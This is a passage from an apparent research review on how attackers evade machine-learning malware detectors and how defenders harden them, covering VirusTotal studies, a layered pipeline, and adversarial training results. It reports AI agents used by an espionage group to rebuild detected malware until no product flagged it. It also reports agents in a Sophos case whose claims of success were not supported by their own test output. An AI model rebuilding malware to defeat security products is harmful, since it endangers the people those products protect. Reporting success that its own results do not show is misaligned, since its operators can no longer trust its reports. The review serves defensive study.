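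Kaspersky argues that its product would survive the failure of one model because it also uses detection rules, other models, behavioural evidence and human analysts. Its own figures partly support this, since the network found only about 60% of the malware that the full product found, and the other layers found the rest. But the company reported no test of the evasive files against the full product.

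### What an online multi-engine scan leaves out

Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues (2021), in *Functionality-preserving Black-box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware*, used VirusTotal, which makes it easy to test many vendors at once, to see whether an attack on a public model would carry over to commercial detectors. They added unused content from benign programs to malware, using an optimiser to choose the content that most lowered the score of a decision-tree model with EMBER features. At its usual threshold, that model caught 95% of unaltered malware. With the largest additions and about 500 queries per file, its detection rate fell to 14%.

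The researchers then uploaded 200 malicious files to VirusTotal before and after the changes. On average, 46.6 of 70 engines detected each original file and 34.5 detected each altered one. They had expected most commercial products to be unaffected.

They also uploaded versions padded with random data, and these evaded almost six more engines than the originals. About half of the effect therefore needed no optimisation at all. The results for nine leading products, which Demetrio and colleagues left unnamed, show how much the reason varied:

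| Product | Original malware detected | With random data added | With chosen benign content added |
|---|---|---|---|
| AV1 | 93.5% | 85.5% | 30.5% |
| AV3 | 85.0% | 46.0% | 43.5% |
| AV5 | 83.5% | 79.0% | 73.0% |
| AV9 | 67.0% | 54.5% | 16.5% |

Demetrio and colleagues think that some products were vulnerable because they use their own static machine-learning models. This fits the results for AV1 and AV9, which random data affected much less than the chosen content did. But random data caused nearly all of the drop in detection for AV3, which looks more like a detector that depends on a hash or on the exact layout of the file.

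These results don't show how many of the altered files would have infected a customer's computer. VirusTotal warns in *Why don't you have statistics comparing antivirus performance?* that its engines are command-line versions, which may lack the behavioural analysis and firewalls of the desktop products. A file that passes the scan might still be stopped when it runs. Some engines also come from products that protect company networks, where vendors can tolerate more false alarms.

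VirusTotal results can also overstate what a retail product detects. VirusTotal says that vendors very often configure their engines specially for the service, for instance with stronger heuristics or signatures still under test. Algaith, Gashi and colleagues measured the difference for nine vendors in *Comparing Detection Capabilities of AntiVirus Products* (2016), sending 3,605 malicious files to each vendor's full product and to its VirusTotal version over 31 days in late 2013. The VirusTotal version detected more for seven of the nine vendors. The gap was usually small, and overall the full products missed malware in 1.5% of scans and the VirusTotal versions in 1.3%. Only AVG's full product caught everything that its VirusTotal version caught.

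The study used ordinary malicious files, so it doesn't show which version is easier to evade, and the products have changed a great deal since 2013. Still, its results are evidence against assuming that the full product is always stronger.

Kaspersky also points out that the VirusTotal average over 70 engines is little guide to how the leading products perform, and that a missed file could be a failure of a learned model, a signature or something else. More recently, *Breaking the Black Box* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 11 real anti-virus products individually and found that their static verdicts still depend mostly on small parts of each file.

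### A layered detector that researchers can take apart

In September 2026, Ponte and colleagues reported how each layer of OBELISK, their open imitation of a commercial pipeline, behaves under attack. The first layer has 236 public signatures and an allow list of 2,648 Windows files. The researchers discarded every signature that flagged a benign program in the training data. The second layer is a static model with 1,000 decision trees, which uses the EMBER features. The third is Nebula, a neural network whose input is a report of what the program did in an emulator.

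They compared 37 configurations, which differ in how much work the early layers save the later ones. In the standard configuration, the static model can condemn a file but cannot clear it. Every file that it does not flag goes on to emulation. The other 36 use the two-threshold filter described earlier, so the static model can also clear files that score below δ. A larger δ means that fewer files need emulation. The researchers tried twelve values of δ, up to about 0.037, with three ways of training the models:

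| Configuration | Files used to train the static model | Reports used to train the dynamic model | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, without the filter | 100,212 | 67,611 | Highest |
| Filter, with full training data | 100,212 | 67,611 | Next, at medium values of δ |
| Filter, with less data for the static model | 79,319 | 67,611 | Next, at medium values of δ |
| Filter, with less data for both models | 79,319 | 3,373 to 59,461 | Lowest |

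The reduced training sets save time because each model learns only from files that earlier layers would have left undecided. Emulating the training files takes by far the most time, and the configurations that use all the reports take at least 100 hours to train.

Faster training barely reduces detection of ordinary malware. The configuration that is fastest to train uses only 3,373 reports and still detects about 96% of malware at a false positive rate of about 1%. A buyer who compared only these two rates would have little reason to choose one that takes longer to train.

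For the attacks, the researchers took 700 malicious files, 100 from each of seven types such as ransomware and keyloggers. They used two classes of change, inserting content from benign programs and appending data to the end of the file. They assumed four levels of attacker knowledge:

- The attacker knows nothing about OBELISK and designs the files against a public model.
- The attacker also has OBELISK's signatures and avoids triggering them.
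- The attacker has OBELISK's static model but not its signatures.
- The attacker has both the signatures and the static model.

The last case is realistic for products that keep these two layers on the customer's machine and run dynamic analysis in the cloud. An attacker who gets past the local layers may have time to do damage before the cloud service responds. None of the four attackers knows OBELISK's thresholds.

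The standard configuration had the highest worst-case detection rate at almost every level of attacker knowledge, and tied for the highest when the attacker had only the static model. It is also by far the slowest, averaging at least four seconds per file. As the attacker's knowledge increased, more of the evasive files also got past the complete system.

Signatures stopped about 75% of the attacks when the attacker didn't know them, but only about 25% when the attacker did. On unaltered files, they correctly classified about 13% of the test set, which would be little more than a quarter of the malware even if all of those files were malicious. This suggests that much of the 75% came from signatures matching the added content by chance.

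### Why layers do not add up

Multiplying the layers' failure rates gives the overall failure rate only if every file has to pass every layer and the layers fail independently. Under those assumptions, three layers that each miss half of the evasive files would together let through one in eight. OBELISK shows how both assumptions can be false.

The filter can let more evasive files through because it clears files that score below δ on the static model without sending them to emulation. Suppose that 400 evasive files get past the signatures and the static model's test for malware. In the standard configuration, all 400 go to emulation, and if the dynamic model catches half of them, 200 get through. If the filter is on and 300 of the 400 score below δ, the filter clears those 300 immediately, and the dynamic model catches 50 of the other 100. A total of 350 files then get through, although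 no model has become any worse. For the files that the filter clears, the attacker has to beat only the static model, which is the one that researchers know best how to attack.

A very small δ also has a drawback. The static model then flags a file as malware only at very high confidence, which leaves many decisions to the less accurate dynamic model. Ponte and colleagues found that the filtered configurations were most robust at medium values of δ. When both models had less training data, even the best configuration detected fewer evasive files than the standard one, though the average loss was under 10%.

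The dynamic layer also gave less independent protection than its position as the last line of defence suggests. The attacks added unused content and did not change the malware's behaviour, so in principle the emulator should have recorded the same actions. But the dynamic model rarely stopped files that had evaded the static one, and it helped only when the researchers trained it on all the reports. In the configuration that was fastest to train, it stopped virtually no attack that had passed the first two layers, even though that system's detection rate on ordinary malware had not fallen.

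This is a weakness of the particular dynamic model more than of dynamic analysis in general. Nebula reads at most 512 tokens (small pieces of text) from each report, and the emulator failed on about a fifth of the training files. Ponte and colleagues chose Nebula because it is among the best published models of its kind, and they see its limits as the limits of current research. A vendor with full virtual machines and far more data may do better, as Microsoft's sandbox did with Bad Rabbit, but its analysis would take longer.

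Attacks also slow the system. Added content makes files larger, which delays feature extraction, and files that get past the first two layers trigger emulation. The researchers plan to study whether an attacker could deliberately overload the dynamic layer this way.

They recommend the standard configuration where robustness matters most and users can wait several seconds for a verdict. For a vendor that has the resources for the training but needs quick verdicts, they suggest the filter with a medium δ and models trained on all the data. This setup keeps most of the robustness and avoids emulating most benign programs.

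The true robustness of all 37 configurations is probably lower than the study found. The researchers did not attack the dynamic layer, because they knew of no stable public tools for it. They designed evasive files against the early layers and then checked whether those files also passed the rest, rather than attacking the whole system directly. A direct attack would have to wait about eight seconds for the emulator after each attempt, so 500 attempts would take over an hour per file, or about a month for all 700 files against a single configuration. That is too slow for a study of 37 configurations, but feasible for an attacker who needs only one working file.

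The signatures probably had an unrealistic advantage too. Ponte and colleagues collected them in April 2025, but the malware in the test set dates from April 2022, so the signature writers had up to three years to study it.

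## What attackers do outside the laboratory

In the studies described so far, researchers played the attacker and tried to defeat a detector. A criminal wants money or information and may have easier ways to get it. How much vendors should spend on robustness depends on how often real attackers try to evade detectors, how often they succeed, and how much harm better detection would have prevented. These quantities can differ widely, because many attempts fail and an attacker who gets malware past a product might have done the same damage some other way.

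### The argument that attackers have easier options

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that researchers have concentrated on attacks that criminals rarely use. The title refers to gradient-based attacks such as the one by Kolosnjaji and colleagues on MalConv. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures involving AI, and found no real incident involving a gradient-based attack.

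They then asked a security company for data from its phishing detector, a deep-learning model that identifies web pages built to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the model gave uncertain results for some 9,000 pages. Most of these were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers also examined a set of pages that looked like deliberate evasion. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) puts their number at 100 and lists the attackers' tricks, such as cropping, masking or stretching a company's logo.

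These pages can't rule out optimised attacks, because the company supplied only pages that its model classified with low confidence. A page disguised well enough to look clearly benign would not have been among them. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet prove the claim in their title. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that claim for network intrusion detection systems but relies on their evidence.

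The economic argument is stronger. Attackers choose the cheapest method that works, and much of the cost is skilled labour. In a 2021 contest, teams had to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries but were the last to submit a solution, while the third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Researchers usually count queries and ignore working hours. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human labour.

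Many intrusions don't depend on getting malware past a detector. TechRadar's *AI is helping hackers make new malware faster and more complex* reports that Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research group, found that weak login controls and attacks through suppliers of online software together account for most intrusions. An attacker with a valid password looks like an employee and can often work with legitimate administration tools. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, says attackers mostly still exploit known, unfixed flaws, only faster and on a larger scale.

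Attackers who do need malware can disguise it easily. In tests by Fleshman and colleagues, ordinary packing made one commercial product miss far more malware. This supports the sceptics' view that criminals seldom need optimised attacks, but it also means that robustness against simple changes matters a great deal. Apruzzese and colleagues do not dispute this, since they complain that simple tactics already work. They also see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common.

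An attacker can also find a model's weaknesses without calculating anything about its inner workings. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who makes random changes, checks the result and keeps whatever helps. This trial and error may take many attempts, but it requires little mathematics and software can automate it.

### AI agents that rewrite detected malware

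The economic argument assumes that adapting malware takes skilled people's time. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case in which AI did much of this work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, investigated a Russian espionage group it calls GTG-20006, which public reports link to Midnight Blizzard. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe.

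The group carried out an adaptive attack during live operations. It used AI agents to check whether security products detected its malware. The agents modified and rebuilt any malware that was detected, and were set up to repeat this until no product flagged it. The group then placed the finished tools on servers for use against victims. It also used Claude to modify and redeploy malware that security products had flagged inside victims' networks.

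Anthropic does not report which products the agents tested, how many rebuilds they needed or how often a victim's anti-virus missed the rebuilt malware. It says that such attackers can now, "at least in theory", get around traditional detections faster than defenders can develop them. It chose its cases because they were notable and says they are not typical of misuse.

Even this group did not rely only on evading detectors. It stole email from at least eight organisations by tricking people into approving access through a cloud service's normal sign-in process, which a better malware detector would probably not have stopped. Some of its Windows malware was also designed to block security updates, so that the victim's computer would not receive new signatures.

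*Pointing a Cursor at evading detection*, from the British security vendor Sophos, describes a similar operation by an attacker whom Sophos linked to ransomware and data theft. The attacker built a laboratory of virtual machines to test malware against products from Sophos, CrowdStrike and Microsoft. AI agents read published security research, helped write the malware and recorded the results, while a person reviewed the work and directed the next round. The operation produced nearly 80 modules covering more than 70 techniques.

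The agents first reported that most of the modules failed and later that almost all of them succeeded. Sophos found that the recorded test output did not necessarily support the later report, and could not explain the difference between the two. The operation therefore clearly shows that the attacker made attempts, but it is only weak evidence that they succeeded. The testing was also risky for the attacker, since Sophos discovered the laboratory when one of the laboratory's machines appeared in a customer's account and set off alerts.

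Malware can also call on an AI model while it runs. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) lists five programs with new AI features and distinguishes those used in real operations from experiments:

| Program | What the AI feature is for | Status in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | Rewriting the program's own code to avoid detection | Experimental |
| PROMPTLOCK | Writing scripts that search, steal and encrypt files | Experimental |
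| PROMPTSTEAL | Writing commands that collect documents and system information | Used in operations |
| QUIETVAULT | Searching the victim's computer for more passwords and keys | Used in operations |
| FRUITSHELL | Misleading security tools that use AI | Used in operations |

PROMPTFLUX attracted attention because one version requested a complete rewrite of its own code from Google's Gemini model every hour. In at least some versions, however, its author had disabled the function that would have installed the new code. Google Threat Intelligence Group concluded that the program could not yet compromise a victim's computer or network. Russian military hackers used PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine, and it worked, but it used AI to write commands, not to disguise itself.

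By May 2026, attackers were using AI-written code to disguise malware in real operations. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, two programs that suspected Russian attackers used against Ukrainian organisations. Both contain large amounts of harmless code that plays no part in the attack. LONGSTREAM checks the computer's daylight-saving setting in 32 places, and comments left by the AI model in CANFAIL identify unused blocks. This resembles the laboratory attacks that add benign content to malware, although the attackers apparently didn't optimise it against any particular model. Google confirms that attackers used this code but does not say whether it helped the malware evade any product.

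### A script with no known signature

Attackers can also avoid signatures without trying to. *Analyzing AI-Augmented Network Enumeration*, by the security company Huntress, describes an intrusion at one of the company's customers on 3 June 2026. The attacker logged in to a Windows server with stolen credentials and, within minutes, ran a script that listed the network's users, computers and groups. About half an hour later, the attacker installed a legitimate file-transfer program for cloud storage that criminals often use to steal data.

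Huntress is confident that an AI model wrote the script. The title described it as "FULLY FIXED", which suggests that the attacker had pasted error messages into a chatbot until the code worked. The attacker had also left in an example server name. The script was noisy and contained nothing to conceal it, but nobody had seen it before, so no vendor could have had its hash. A well-known tool for the same job would have been easy to recognise.

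Mascellino (2026), in *Vibe-Coded Malware Caught in Active Directory Attack*, reports that hashes and signatures were useless against the script. This is plausible for hashes, but Huntress doesn't describe testing the script against any anti-virus product. A signature for a common fragment of code, or a model trained on similar scripts, might still have flagged it. Huntress recommends monitoring the script's behaviour instead, because it had to query the network whatever its code looked like. Huntress has a commercial interest in this advice because it sells such a monitoring service, but its reasoning agrees with what Saul and colleagues say about dynamic analysis.

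It is also unclear how much a better detector would have helped. The attacker already had a working login and later used another, well-known tool to look for shared files. Blocking the script might have delayed the attacker by only a few minutes, unless the alert had led someone to disconnect the server.

### Why counts of AI-linked malware mislead

Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) covers 405 files from Palo Alto Networks' sandbox service, VirusTotal and published research. A file qualified if AI was part of how it worked, how it reached victims or just how it was branded, so the collection ranged from ransomware that queries a language model to ordinary programs with "ChatGPT" in their file names.

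Unit 42 then looked for the hashes of these files in records from customers' computers between December 2024 and June 2025. It found 12 of the 405, or 3%, and its product raised alerts for all 12. Most of the others were demonstrations by researchers, files that security teams used to test their defences, or conventional malware with an AI label. Some of the demonstration ransomware gave a payment address from which nobody could have recovered the money.

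This is good evidence that public collections exaggerate how much AI malware reaches victims. Unit 42 also claims that "The AI component does not evade detection", but its data cannot establish this. Its search could find only files that someone had already collected and linked to AI, and malware that every product missed would probably not have been among them. The search also relied on hashes, so it would have missed any new versions of these files that an attacker had rewritten for each victim.

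The records from customers' computers also end 14 months before Unit 42 published its analysis, so they cannot include any of the 2026 cases described above. The perfect detection rate is based on only 12 files, eight of which were versions of one ransomware program, FunkSec. Even if all 12 files had been unrelated, a product that missed one such file in five would catch all 12 about 7% of the time (0.8¹² ≈ 0.07).

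The 3% figure can also understate attackers' success, because most of the 405 files were never meant to attack anyone, so their absence from customers' computers is not a failure. The most widespread of the 12 was a fake recipe application that reached more than 50 organisations. The attackers used a signing certificate, which required no AI, to give it a valid-looking digital signature that at first kept static analysis from flagging it. Behavioural checks and the cloud sandbox then identified it, and Unit 42 reports that it never ran successfully on a protected computer.

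Arctic Wolf, another security company, reported more alarming figures. It used rules that look for traces of AI, such as tutorial-style comments and emoji, to select 22,331 files from February 2025 to February 2026. When Arctic Wolf collected the files, 39% had no detections from signature-based anti-virus. But some of the programs could not run because they relied on a component the AI model had invented. The company linked only 1.4% of the files to known attackers or targeted attacks. The 39% also doesn't show that AI made the files harder to detect, because there was no comparable set of malware written by people.

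Both collections probably miss the most careful attackers. Lindsay Kaye, a threat analyst interviewed in *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope* (Zorz, 2026), explains that compiling source code removes its comments. Rules that search for such comments will therefore mostly find scripts and the work of people who don't remove the traces they leave. An attacker who uses AI well may leave nothing that marks the malware as AI-written.

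### Attempts, successes and preventable harm

The share of real attacks that adapt malware to a detector is unknown, and investigators have counted attempts only indirectly. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 and found that 67.3%, or about 560, had used AI to write malware, according to *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. These are only the accounts that one company caught, and writing malware is not the same as adapting it to a detector.

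Successful evasion is harder to count, because a vendor cannot easily record what its product fails to detect. Researchers can find some of the missed files by scanning old files again, and the EMBER2024 challenge set contains thousands of malicious files that were initially missed. The set does not show whether attackers had deliberately disguised these files, or whether a full product would have stopped them when they ran.

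No published figure appears to measure how much harm better detection would have prevented. Even basic numbers are often missing. According to Matthews, Google found an AI system that attacked computers running out-of-date software, along with data stolen from its victims, but did not disclose how many organisations the system had breached.

To estimate how many harmful intrusions hardening would prevent, researchers would have to follow each intrusion from start to finish. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 harmful intrusions depend on malware, and that in 40 of these the malware gets through because the attacker adapted it to the detector. If the attacker could have done the same damage another way in half of those 40 cases, a detector that caught all the adapted malware would have prevented harm in 20 intrusions, or 2% of the total. These numbers are invented, and the true share could be far higher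 or lower. Whether hardening is worthwhile depends heavily on that share. Companies that investigate breaches probably hold much of the evidence, since they can see which files a product missed and what the attacker did next.

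## Hardening existing detectors by retraining and added checks

Vendors usually harden a detector through adversarial training, which retrains the model on evasive files. They can instead leave the model unchanged and add a second one that checks its verdicts.

The case for hardening is mostly practical. The features and the rest of the product stay the same, so a vendor can start quickly and improve the detector a little with each update. The main objection is that a hardened detector detects only attacks that resemble those in its training data, and attackers can use others.

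### How adversarial training works

Adversarial training is a loop:

1. Alter known malware until the current model classifies it as benign, while keeping the malware working.
2. Label the altered files as malicious and add them to the training data.
3. Retrain the model.
4. Attack the retrained model, and repeat the process with the files that evade it.

The loop is necessary because the retrained model may catch files designed to evade the old one, but it misses others that the old one caught.

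In mathematical terms, the aim is to find the model parameters θ that make this total, taken over all the training files, as small as possible:

Σ [ λ · max L(f(x′, θ), y) + (1 − λ) · L(f(x, θ), y) ], with the maximum over all x′ in P(x)

Here x is a file, y is its correct label and f(x, θ) is the model's output. The loss L grows as the output moves away from the correct label. P(x) is the set of permitted altered versions of x, and the maximum selects the version with the highest loss. If a malicious file has three altered versions that score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, training uses the one that scores 0.2. The weight λ, often 0.5, balances altered files against unaltered ones. An early application to malware, *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware* (2018), notes that previous studies had only retrained models on evasive examples, without this worst-case objective.

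In practice, nobody can find the true maximum, because a program has too many altered versions to check. Researchers instead run an attack and train on the worst version it finds. The objection to hardening starts from the fact that this training covers only the changes the chosen attack makes, rather than every change in P(x), as the formula does.

Even running the attack takes a lot of computing time. A short calculation can turn an image into a usable training example, but for a program, software has to disassemble the code, find changes that preserve its behaviour, and test how each one affects the score. In *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, Lucas, Pai and colleagues (2023) started from an attack that took an average of 4,424 seconds per file. One pass through their training data required about 220,000 altered files, which would have taken 31 years. They reduced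 this to between one and ten days by stopping each attack early, removing inefficiencies from the code, and dividing the work among more than 140 processes on 13 servers.

### Gains and gaps in a raw-byte model

Lucas and colleagues used three attacks to harden the raw-byte network MalConv. One replaced instructions with equivalent ones, another moved pieces of code and filled the gaps with instructions that do nothing, and the third added data at the end of the file. The attacker had perfect knowledge of the model. The researchers tested each hardened model on 100 malicious files, with the threshold set to flag 0.1% of benign programs.

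Training on an attack greatly reduced its success rate. In the best cases, the rate fell from 90% to 5% for moved code, from 26% to 6% for replaced instructions and from 84% to 30% for added data. Detection of unaltered malware also fell, from 96% to between 90% and 95%.

The training files had to be evasive. After training on files whose code had been moved at random, without using the model to guide the changes, the detector still missed 78% of code-moving attacks. But the training attacks did not have to be as strong as the real ones. Training with a single round of guided changes per file cut the success rate of code-moving attacks to 30%, even though the attacker in the test could use up to 200 rounds. Stronger training could also be harmful. Training on files with larger amounts of added data reduced detection of unaltered malware from 96% to 17%.

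*Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months* (Lucas, Lin and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by the same group, compares the most robust model from each kind of training. The first three columns of figures give the share of malicious files that evaded each model. The figures for moved code and added data are for the largest changes tested, up to 5% of the file's size.

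| Files used for hardening | Replaced instructions | Moved code | Added data | Unaltered malware detected | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 99% | 95% | 96% | – |
| Replaced instructions | 7% | 88% | 94% | 96% | 341 days |
| Moved code | 13% | 11% | 71% | 93% | 117 days |
| Added data | 19% | 80% | 50% | 87% | 6 days |
| All three | 13% | 21% | 33% | 91% | 173 days |
| Altered files that need not run | 10% | 16% | 17% | 96% | 11 days |

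Much of this supports the objection. The model trained on replaced instructions resists that attack but still misses 88% and 94% of the files from the other two. Protection does carry over a little, since training on moved code also makes added data less effective. The 2023 study also tested the model trained on all three attacks against several other changes to a file's structure. It still detected 49% of the altered files, compared with 23% for the original model. Some of the files it missed may no longer have worked, because the tool that made the changes sometimes breaks programs.

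The last row of the table suggests that a vendor can skip the most demanding part of the process, which is making sure that altered training files still run. For this method, the researchers overwrote blocks of bytes with values chosen to mislead the model, whether or not the file still ran. They also hid random parts of each file during training so that the model could not depend on a few bytes. The resulting model was the most robust overall and detected as much unaltered malware as the original.

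Its figures probably overstate robustness somewhat. The researchers trained 375 versions and chose the most robust one using the same 100 files on which they reported its score. The 17% also covers only the most successful attack, so an attacker who can try several would probably do better.

### A model type from a commercial product

Adversarial training can also harden a model that judges programs by their behaviour. *How to Train your Antivirus* (Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2024) studies a type of neural network used in a well-known commercial anti-virus product. One of the researchers works at Gen Digital, the company behind Avast and Norton. The network's input is a sandbox report of what each program did.

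The researchers trained the network on reports from 26,200 programs. They then used an automated attacker to alter the reports, allowing only changes that a working program could produce. It could add entries of any kind and replace most of them, but it could not remove any, since that might require rewriting the malware. After each of 15 rounds of attacks, they retrained the network on both the altered and original reports.

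Before training, the attacker could make the network misclassify 80.2% of the malicious reports with up to 2,000 changes, and often needed only about ten. After training, a new attacker succeeded on 1.6% of them, and on none when limited to 1,000 changes. Both limits are generous to the attacker, since an average report has about 1,000 entries. Accuracy on unaltered reports was 99.0% before training and 99.1% after it.

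Altering the reports directly took 45 hours, whereas building and running a new program for every change would have taken about seven years. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues point out that this gives defenders an advantage, because they need only a realistic description of a program, while an attacker needs a real one. The researchers modified the sandbox software to show that running programs could produce such reports, and checked a handful of cases by hand.

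They also tried ordinary gradient-based training, which ignores whether a program could produce the altered report. It barely helped, leaving attack success at 71.8%. For raw bytes, by contrast, training on files that could not run worked well, probably because an attacker can set added bytes almost freely, so the broken files still looked much like real attacks. Changes to a sandbox report that ignore what programs can do may look nothing like a real attack.

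The near-perfect result comes from a narrow test. The malware came from only three families, which the researchers chose because they act maliciously even without a network connection. The new attacker could make only the kinds of changes the detector had already learned to resist. The researchers' theorem links robustness to the success rate of the best possible attacker with a given set of changes. But they measured the success of an attacker they had trained, and a better one might find evasive reports that it missed.

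### Protection against new attackers and new changes

A hardened detector may face an attacker who uses the changes it was trained on in a new way, or one who uses changes it was not trained on. The best evidence on the difference comes from *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, August 2026), which presents an automated attack that adds code from benign apps to Android malware, as Pierazzi and colleagues had done. The attack received only the detector's verdict, without a score, and could submit each app at most 20 times. On average across seven detectors, 78.8% of the malware evaded detection, compared with 65.2% for the best earlier attack under the same conditions.

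McFadden and colleagues then used a version of the attack with full access to the detector for 15 rounds of adversarial training. They repeated the training with the earlier attack, which Pierazzi and colleagues had designed, and tested both sets of hardened detectors against both attacks:

| Detectors trained on | Success of REPLICANT | Success of the earlier attack |
|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 9.9% | 16.3% |
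| The earlier attack | 62.4% | 35.6% |

The attackers in this test knew everything about the detector, so a better baseline for these figures is the 99.9% of attempts in which REPLICANT, with full access, evaded the original detectors in a related test. The improvement is therefore larger than the 78.8% suggests, and it extends to an attack that the detectors had not trained on. McFadden and colleagues attribute this to the variety of evasive apps that REPLICANT produces, while the earlier attack keeps using a small set of changes. One result was weaker than the average suggests, since a neural network trained on REPLICANT still missed 51% of the apps from the earlier attack.

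Training on REPLICANT also lowered the detectors' average F1 score in the first month of testing, from 0.80 to 0.75. The largest fall, from 0.79 to 0.61, was in SecSVM, the hardened version of DREBIN. Over three years without updates, the retrained detectors did slightly better on average than the originals, with an F1 score of 0.30 against 0.27, but both scores are too low for a detector in use.

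Both attacks chose from the same collection of code fragments. To see what happens when an attacker has new fragments, McFadden and colleagues repeated the training with only half of the collection. REPLICANT then succeeded 8.7% of the time when limited to the same half, but 91.3% of the time when it could use the whole collection. The extra fragments were just more code from benign apps.

This strongly supports the objection. Training protected the detectors against a new way of choosing among known changes, but gave little protection once the attacker had more changes to choose from. A defender can respond by collecting more fragments, and training on the full collection worked well against attackers limited to it. But an attacker can always take code from other apps. Gimenez and colleagues' monotone detector, which they compare with adversarial training, is meant to avoid this arms race.

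Testing with the wrong attacks can also hide a defence's weaknesses. PAD-SMA, a hardened Android detector, kept its accuracy above 83.45% against 15 gradient-based attacks with no limit on the number of changes. *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems* (2025) reports a new attack that evaded it 36.34% of the time by altering fewer than ten features, and 94.56% of the time without a limit. This was a feature-space attack, so these rates may overstate the risk from working apps, but the original tests clearly made the detector look more robust than it was.

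*On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers* (2024) examines ten aspects of the training process and finds that training on highly evasive examples from a stronger attack does not guarantee success either. The results also depend on the data, the features and the type of model, so a vendor cannot assume that a method that worked on one detector will work on another.

### Updates that lose earlier detections

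An update can improve a detector overall but make it worse on particular files, which researchers call regression. The new version may miss malware that the old one caught, or flag a benign program that the old one passed. If the new version catches 300 malicious files that the old one missed, but misses 100 that the old one caught, the total improves by 200, yet criminals can use those 100 files again. A new false alarm can also crash the computer if the detector blocks part of Windows, as faulty security updates have done.

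*Updating Windows Malware Detectors* (Kozak, Demetrio and colleagues, 2024) proposes a separate checker, EXE-scanner, to avoid this problem. The existing detector examines every file first, and EXE-scanner then checks the files that passed for signs of disguise. It can change a benign verdict to malicious but not the reverse, so the combined system still catches all the malware that the existing detector catches. The researchers trained EXE-scanner on benign programs and about 119,000 evasive files, leaving out unaltered malware because the existing detector should already catch it.

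They compared the checker with two forms of adversarial training, using decision trees with EMBER features as the original detector. One form trained the original model further on the evasive files, and the other trained a new model from scratch on all the data. The table shows the share of evasive files that each version detected. In brackets is the number of malicious files that the original caught but the updated version missed, out of about 16,300 in the test.

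| False positive rate | Original | With EXE-scanner | Extra training | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91% | 97% (0) | 98% (31) | 98% (169) |
| 0.1% | 52% | 78% (0) | 65% (64) | 87% (630) |
| 0.01% | 32% | 71% (0) | 38% (242) | 32% (2,305) |

At a false positive rate of 1%, all three updates work about equally well, with adversarial training slightly ahead. At 0.1%, which is closer to what many products need, training from scratch detects the most evasive files but loses 630 earlier detections. At 0.01%, only the checker helps much. The checker also caused no new false alarms, partly because its threshold was set on the same benign files.

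All three methods are quick once the evasive files exist. Extra training took 24 seconds, the checker took about five minutes to train, and training from scratch took 23 minutes. The checker is also easy to combine with other products. Kozak and colleagues applied it to the files that ten commercial engines on VirusTotal had not flagged. The engines detected between 76% and 97% of the evasive files on their own and between 89% and 98% with the checker, again without any new false alarms. These results are good evidence that hardening is practical, though VirusTotal's engines may differ from the full products.

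The attackers in these comparisons had not designed their files to evade the checker, so the researchers ran seven attacks directly against detectors that included it. The combined detectors still caught at least 87% of the files from five of the attacks, but only 39% and 18% from the other two, compared with 29% and 10% without the checker. An analysis of the checker's decisions found that it often relies on traces left by particular attack tools, such as an unusually large file. This may explain its vulnerability, since a different tool may not leave those traces. A large benign program could also cause a false alarm.

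All three methods worked less well on newer files. The training data contained nothing from after 2021, and the researchers tested the same models, with the same thresholds, on files from 2022 to 2024. At the 1% setting, the original model detected 69.6% of the evasive files. The checker raised this only to 69.7%, while extra training raised it to 77.9%. The model trained from scratch detected 51.8% and missed 1,640 malicious files that the original caught. At the 0.1% setting, none of the three was more than a percentage point better than the original.

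Regular updates can keep a detector accurate, but they may undo its hardening unless they include adversarial training. McFadden and colleagues updated their hardened Android detectors every month with 400 newly labelled apps. Over three years, the average F1 score rose from 0.30 to 0.48, but the success rate of attackers with full access rose from 0.1% to 19.4%. When each monthly update also included evasive versions of the new malware, the F1 score was 0.49 and attack success stayed at 0.6%. These success rates are probably too low, because the attackers did not adapt as the detectors changed. Still, the comparison suggests that a vendor should repeat adversarial training with every update, which makes it a recurring cost for as long as the detector is in use.

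## Detectors designed to be robust from the start

Adversarial training protects a detector against the kinds of changes it was trained on, but attackers can find others. Some researchers therefore design detectors that provably withstand a whole class of changes, including ones nobody has tried yet.

The two main designs for robust detectors are monotone and voting detectors. With a monotone detector, adding material to a file never helps the attacker. A voting detector judges many parts or incomplete copies of a file separately and takes the majority verdict, so a limited change to the file can affect only some of the votes.

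### A definition of robustness

Gimenez and colleagues define robustness by the kinds of changes an attacker can make, whatever their size. Let M be a set of allowed changes, such as adding a section to a file or importing another function. They write P ≤_M P′ if an attacker can turn program P into program P′ using only changes in M, repeated as needed. The relation often holds in only one direction. If M lets the attacker add sections but not remove them, a program with four sections can become one with nine, but not the reverse.

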